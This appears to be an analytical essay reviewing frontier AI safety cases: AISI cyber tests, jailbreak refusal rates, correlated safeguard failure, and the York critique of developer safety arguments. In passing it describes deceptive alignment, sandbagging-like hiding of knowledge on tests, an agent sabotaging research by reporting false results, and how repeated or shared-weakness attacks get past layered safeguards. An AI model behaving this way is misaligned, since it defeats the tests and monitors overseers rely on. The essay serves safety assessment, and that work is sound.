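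AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, removed most of the basis for that argument. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On this test, the margin of safety disappeared between one model and the next, without the warning that a gradual decline would have given developers.

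AISI's test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not prove that the models could break into any real company. But an inability argument depends on the model failing its proxy tasks, so a success removes the argument's support even if the real attack would be harder. AISI also ran the tests with the models' safeguards off. This was the right way to test inability, since the claim is about what a model could do without restrictions, but it means the tests did not measure how well the safeguards work.

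Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily. In the BIG template, this moves the argument from the inability branch to the branch where controls reduce the risk, so the argument depends mainly on how good those controls are.

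On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is a large improvement on the success rates in the tens of percent that worried McDermid and colleagues. It is still 85,000 times their figure of one dangerous failure in a million, though their figure is per operation or hour of use and the 8.5% is per deliberate attack. If one request in ten thousand were an attack of this kind, about 8.5 requests in a million would get past the refusals. But attackers can try again, and with 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would get through at least once about 83% of the time.

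Developers therefore use several safeguards together, and this is where common cause failure matters most. Suppose there are *n* safeguards and each misses a fraction *p* of attacks independently of the others, except that a fraction *c* of attacks exploits a weakness they all share. The fraction that gets past everything is then:

c + (1 − c) · pⁿ

If six safeguards each miss one attack in ten and share no weakness, one attack in a million gets through. If only one attack in a hundred exploits a weakness they all share, slightly more than one in a hundred gets through, and adding more safeguards of the same kind will hardly change that. A developer that claims a very low failure rate has to show that its safeguards fail independently, which is hard if most of them are language models trained on similar data.

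The new ability also matters to organisations that never use the model. Constantin reported that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. Even if the hospital in the illustration had chosen a different company's model, it would still have to ask whether an attacker using Astra could switch off its dose limit. It would have to add the attack to the hazards in its system module, although its own tool had not changed. Habli and colleagues expected something like this when they called for closer integration of safety and security work.

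## What Habli and colleagues criticise in AISI and developer safety cases

In the BIG paper, Habli and colleagues call AI researchers' work on safety cases for frontier models significant, and they find it reassuring that developers have published their own sketches. Anthropic, for example, published three sketches of safety-case components in 2024.

A year after the BIG paper, Feakins and colleagues were much more critical. They called this whole body of work "alignment safety cases" and listed thirteen examples from AISI, AI companies and research groups such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. They describe it as "immensely influential" and praise the rigour of its testing methods, but they think it takes the name and the diagrams from safety engineering and omits much of the method.

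### A borrowed justification

Feakins and colleagues start with the reasons AI researchers gave for using safety cases at all. They reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries use safety cases.
2. Those industries have techniques that developers can carry over to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

The second step fails if developers don't actually carry the techniques over. A developer that presents only test results when it releases a model cannot appeal to the nuclear industry's experience, because it is not doing what that industry does. Feakins and colleagues think such a developer should call its document something else. One of their examples is a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The template links the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly to evidence,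 with no argument for why the evidence supports it.

The complaint about the template is fair, but the general argument holds only if *no* relevant technique has carried over, and several have. Clymer and colleagues draw their arguments in GSN and model their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, an established method in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, one of the leading methods for building safety cases, to the same cyber template. The argument therefore shows at most that the justification gets weaker as the methods diverge.

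*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of other industries, but most of its argument for safety cases doesn't depend on that comparison. Writing out an argument exposes gaps in a developer's reasoning that test results alone would hide. If a safeguard stops working, a reader can see which claims depended on it. The usual argument for setting goals rather than rules applies to a technology that changes so quickly, and only a handful of rich companies would have to bear the cost. The reader also starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer carries the burden of proof.

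Some AISI researchers also use safety cases to plan research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes breaking a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on at the same time. Even a safety case that no regulator would accept is useful for this, because researchers can see from its gaps what to work on.

None of this shows that a safety case is a good enough basis for releasing a dangerous model. That would require evidence that the method tends to catch unsafe systems, and the only track record comes from other industries, where Habli admits it is thin. The York argument is therefore a serious objection to a company using a safety case to justify releasing a model, but a very weak one to a researcher using it as a plan.

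### Tests on a finished model

The main criticism, from Feakins and colleagues, is that alignment safety cases justify releasing a model on the grounds that its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do test how engines cope with bird strikes, but those tests are one step in a much longer argument.

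An AI developer following this example would start work on safety before training. It might remove material about weapons from the training data. Its managers might also consider the risks of a new architecture, such as one that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read, before anyone builds it.

There is a good reason beyond tradition to want this kind of evidence. If a model fails to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may lack the knowledge, be refusing to share it, or be hiding it, and the test alone does not distinguish these. If the developer also filtered the relevant chemistry out of the training data, it is more likely that the model lacks the knowledge.

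The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues best, because they largely leave out everything before the finished model. They "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and mention only in passing that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. They do cover what happens after release. Their safety case holds for a limited "deployment window", and they want auditors to keep monitoring the system and to revoke its certification if, say, users find a new jailbreak.

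Buhl and colleagues do address the whole life of the system. They want developers to build the safety case gradually during design and training, so that safety is not "tagged on at the end", and to use early drafts to choose safeguards such as data filtering. After release, the developer would compare the model's actual rate of refusing harmful requests with the rate the safety case assumed. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but rightly call it brief. Buhl and colleagues' worked example is an inability argument that relies on capability tests, so they have not yet applied their advice about the whole life of the system to the argument itself.

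AISI's position is closer to York's than the criticism suggests. In August 2024 AISI defined a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context". A 2025 paper by Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and colleagues at AISI, also called *Safety Cases*, discusses steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues find the detail minimal. An accompanying post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, gives what amounts to a small example of through-life assurance. Engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing from a bank could consult a safety case that the developer keeps updating during development.

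Habli and colleagues have two more specific objections to Hilton and colleagues. They object to a separate "pretraining safety case" because they think it would break up an assessment that ought to be holistic. This is not very convincing, since the BIG argument also comes in modules, and a safety case written before training begins would give a company its earliest chance to cancel a dangerous project. Their other objection is better. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems, and reply that these arguments probably matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. The Uber crash in Tempe, where a poor safety culture contributed to a pedestrian's death, supports their view. AISI's 2024 agenda also lists the organisation of the AI company as one kind of evidence that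 a safety case should use.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), also from AISI, fits the York criticism least well, because its argument depends on how the developer made the model and it names a fairly specific setting. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. To make the agent honest, the developer would train it through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers, and would continue the training while the agent was in use. Feakins and colleagues cite the sketch in their own safety argument as a source of controls on deception.

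The charge is therefore fair when applied to Clymer and colleagues and to inability arguments, but too broad for the whole field. The BIG paper also complicates the charge by admitting that designing for safety is among the hardest aims to achieve for frontier models. The sepsis team could add a penalty to the training code and predict roughly what it would do, but the developer of a large language model often cannot predict how a change in the training data will affect behaviour and has to test for it. Developers rely on tests partly from habit and partly because they have little else. AISI's researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet write "full and correct safety cases" for frontier systems.

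### Hazards first, argument second

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers begin with a risk assessment and base the safety argument on its results. The developer enters each hazard in a hazard log, a running record where they can also assign someone to deal with it. After the usual steps to remove hazards and reduce risks, a named "risk owner" must either accept the residual risk or spend more money to reduce it.

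They illustrate this with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model learns about these from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer can then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on human ratings of its answers, to make it refuse dangerous requests. Because RLHF is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. RLHF can also make a model more sycophantic, or too eager to agree with its user, and the risk owner may accept that.

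The last step is the most useful part of the example because a measure against one hazard has created another, and a named person has to accept that trade-off in the log. Developers already publish much of the information needed for such a log in system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests, but a system card does not have to record who accepted which remaining risk, or why.

A residual risk is harder to accept when nobody knows its size. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used deliberative alignment to cut scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest a developer could treat the remainder as residual risk. But those percentages count only the scheming that testers detected, so a risk owner who accepted the remainder would also be accepting an unknown amount that the tests missed.

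The paper ends with its sample safety argument in GSN. In the diagram, the top goal rules out catastrophic impact in an operating context that the developer fills in. The paper gives public release and critical transport infrastructure as example contexts. The text restates the goal without the context.

The top goal covers two hazardous events. The first is the model giving CBRN material to people who should not have it. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different aims. For each, the developer must show sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The controls on CBRN material include filtering the training data, checking users' identities and monitoring the model's output. The controls on deception include training by debate and examining the model's internal workings for signs that it detects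 when it is being tested.

The operating context has little effect on anything below the top goal. The same two events and nearly the same controls would appear whether the model answered questions from the public or helped run a railway. An engineer analysing the railway would start with collisions and signals, and would probably consider nerve agents late or not at all. Habli and colleagues insist that safety depends on context, but their argument is surprisingly general, nearly as general as the work they criticise.

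Much of the evidence in the sketch also consists of test results, with the numbers left as "X%". The evidence for data filtering is the fall in harmful CBRN answers compared with earlier models, and the evidence for written rules is the number of hours a red team needs to find a jailbreak. This improves on a bare inability argument because each result is tied to a decision the developer made, so a critic can ask whether that decision explains the result.

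Feakins and colleagues are also inconsistent about standards, though this is less serious. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for wanting to turn parts of safety cases into "hard standards", because a safety case is supposed to stay flexible. But they also recommend that frontier AI develop something like Safety Integrity Levels, the industry targets for how far a safety function must reduce a risk. The proposals differ, but both are based on the view that flexible arguments need some fixed requirements. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that McDermid was expressing doubts about integrity levels in 2001.

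### ALARP and extreme harm

Multiplying likelihood by severity works poorly as a measure of risk when the harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Any likelihood above zero would then give an infinite risk, so a careful developer would look no better than a reckless one. They think ALARP eases the problem, because its test of gross disproportion lets a risk owner release a system that still carries some risk.

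In fact ALARP makes the problem worse. It allows a developer to stop adding precautions when the next one satisfies

C > k · Δp · S

where C is the cost of the precaution, Δp is the reduction in the likelihood of the harm, S is the severity expressed in money, and k is a number greater than one that makes the disproportion "gross". If S is infinite, no finite cost is ever large enough, so the developer can never stop.

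A finite figure does not help much. Suppose extinction means eight billion deaths and a regulator values preventing each death at £2 million. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million would prevent an average of 8,000 deaths a year, worth £16 billion a year before multiplying by k. ALARP would then require almost any precaution a company could afford, including a long delay. That might be right, but it does not give the risk owner the permission to proceed that Feakins and colleagues have in mind.

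A more helpful part of British practice is to divide risk into three regions, as Buhl and colleagues explain industries often do. The highest is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it, the lowest needs no further action, and ALARP applies only in between. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets the upper limit for a member of the public at a one in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower limit at about one in a million.

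Those limits protect individuals, and they give strange results for a harm that would kill everyone at once. A one in a million yearly chance of extinction would put each person at the lower limit, where regulators normally stop worrying, although the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. The Executive is stricter about accidents with many victims. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, but it set that limit with industrial sites in mind.

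As an example of a limit for AI, Buhl and colleagues give a yearly chance of less than one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For an event that kills exactly 1,000, that is an average of 0.0001 deaths a year. To keep the same average for an event that kills eight billion, the yearly chance would have to be below about one in 80 trillion, a figure that no conceivable test of a language model could support.

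Clymer and colleagues suggest a more workable approach, borrowed from aviation, in which regulators set a lower acceptable likelihood for each more severe class of harm. Extinction would have its own limit, chosen through some public process, so nobody would have to multiply a likelihood by an infinite severity. ALARP could still apply below that limit. The difficulty would then be showing that a model was below it, a problem ALARP was never meant to solve. In the conference version of their paper, published in July 2026, Feakins and colleagues kept ALARP but dropped the passage about infinite severity.

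### Risk cases and risk reports

Clymer and colleagues want regulators to weigh each safety case against an independent "risk case", as in a trial. They also want regulators to fund the experts who write the risk cases, so that at least as much effort goes into finding problems as into explaining them away.

Writing with McDermid and Jia, Habli saw possible merit in using risk cases alongside safety cases, but with Feakins and Morgan he objects to the idea. They argue that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

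The later objection is weak. Feakins and colleagues do not give the ministry's reasons, and a regulator's refusal to replace one document with another is little evidence about whether it should read both. The proposal also came from within their own tradition. Haddon-Cave suggested risk cases after investigating the Nimrod crash, because he wanted reviewers to look for possible failures. AISI has adopted part of the idea without using the name. Its researchers describe a process in which a red team can reject a safety case before it reaches the decision-maker. In 2024 AISI also noted that Google DeepMind's framework included a "safety case with red team validation" at one of its levels of protection.

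Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, would rather developers publish risk reports, which assess how dangerous a system is, than safety cases. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, an online survey of opinion, quotes his worry about "bad epistemic effects" on researchers whose job is to argue that a model is safe. People who spend months defending a conclusion tend to come to believe it and may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. He also expects safety cases to have only a small effect on what companies do, particularly the less responsible ones.

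Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is really criticising alignment safety cases. They say that a safety case in their own tradition gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he wants. They count him as an ally because he has rediscovered their old complaint about paper safety.

This answers only part of Greenblatt's objection. He worries about the pressure on people who have to argue for safety, and starting earlier does not remove it. The pressure could increase, because the engineers would be defending their own decisions for years instead of weeks. The best protection in the York proposal is the hazard log, which records what could go wrong without requiring anyone to argue that it won't. A developer that published its log and the residual risks it had accepted would give outsiders much of what Greenblatt wants from a risk report, though its own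 staff would still choose what went into the log.
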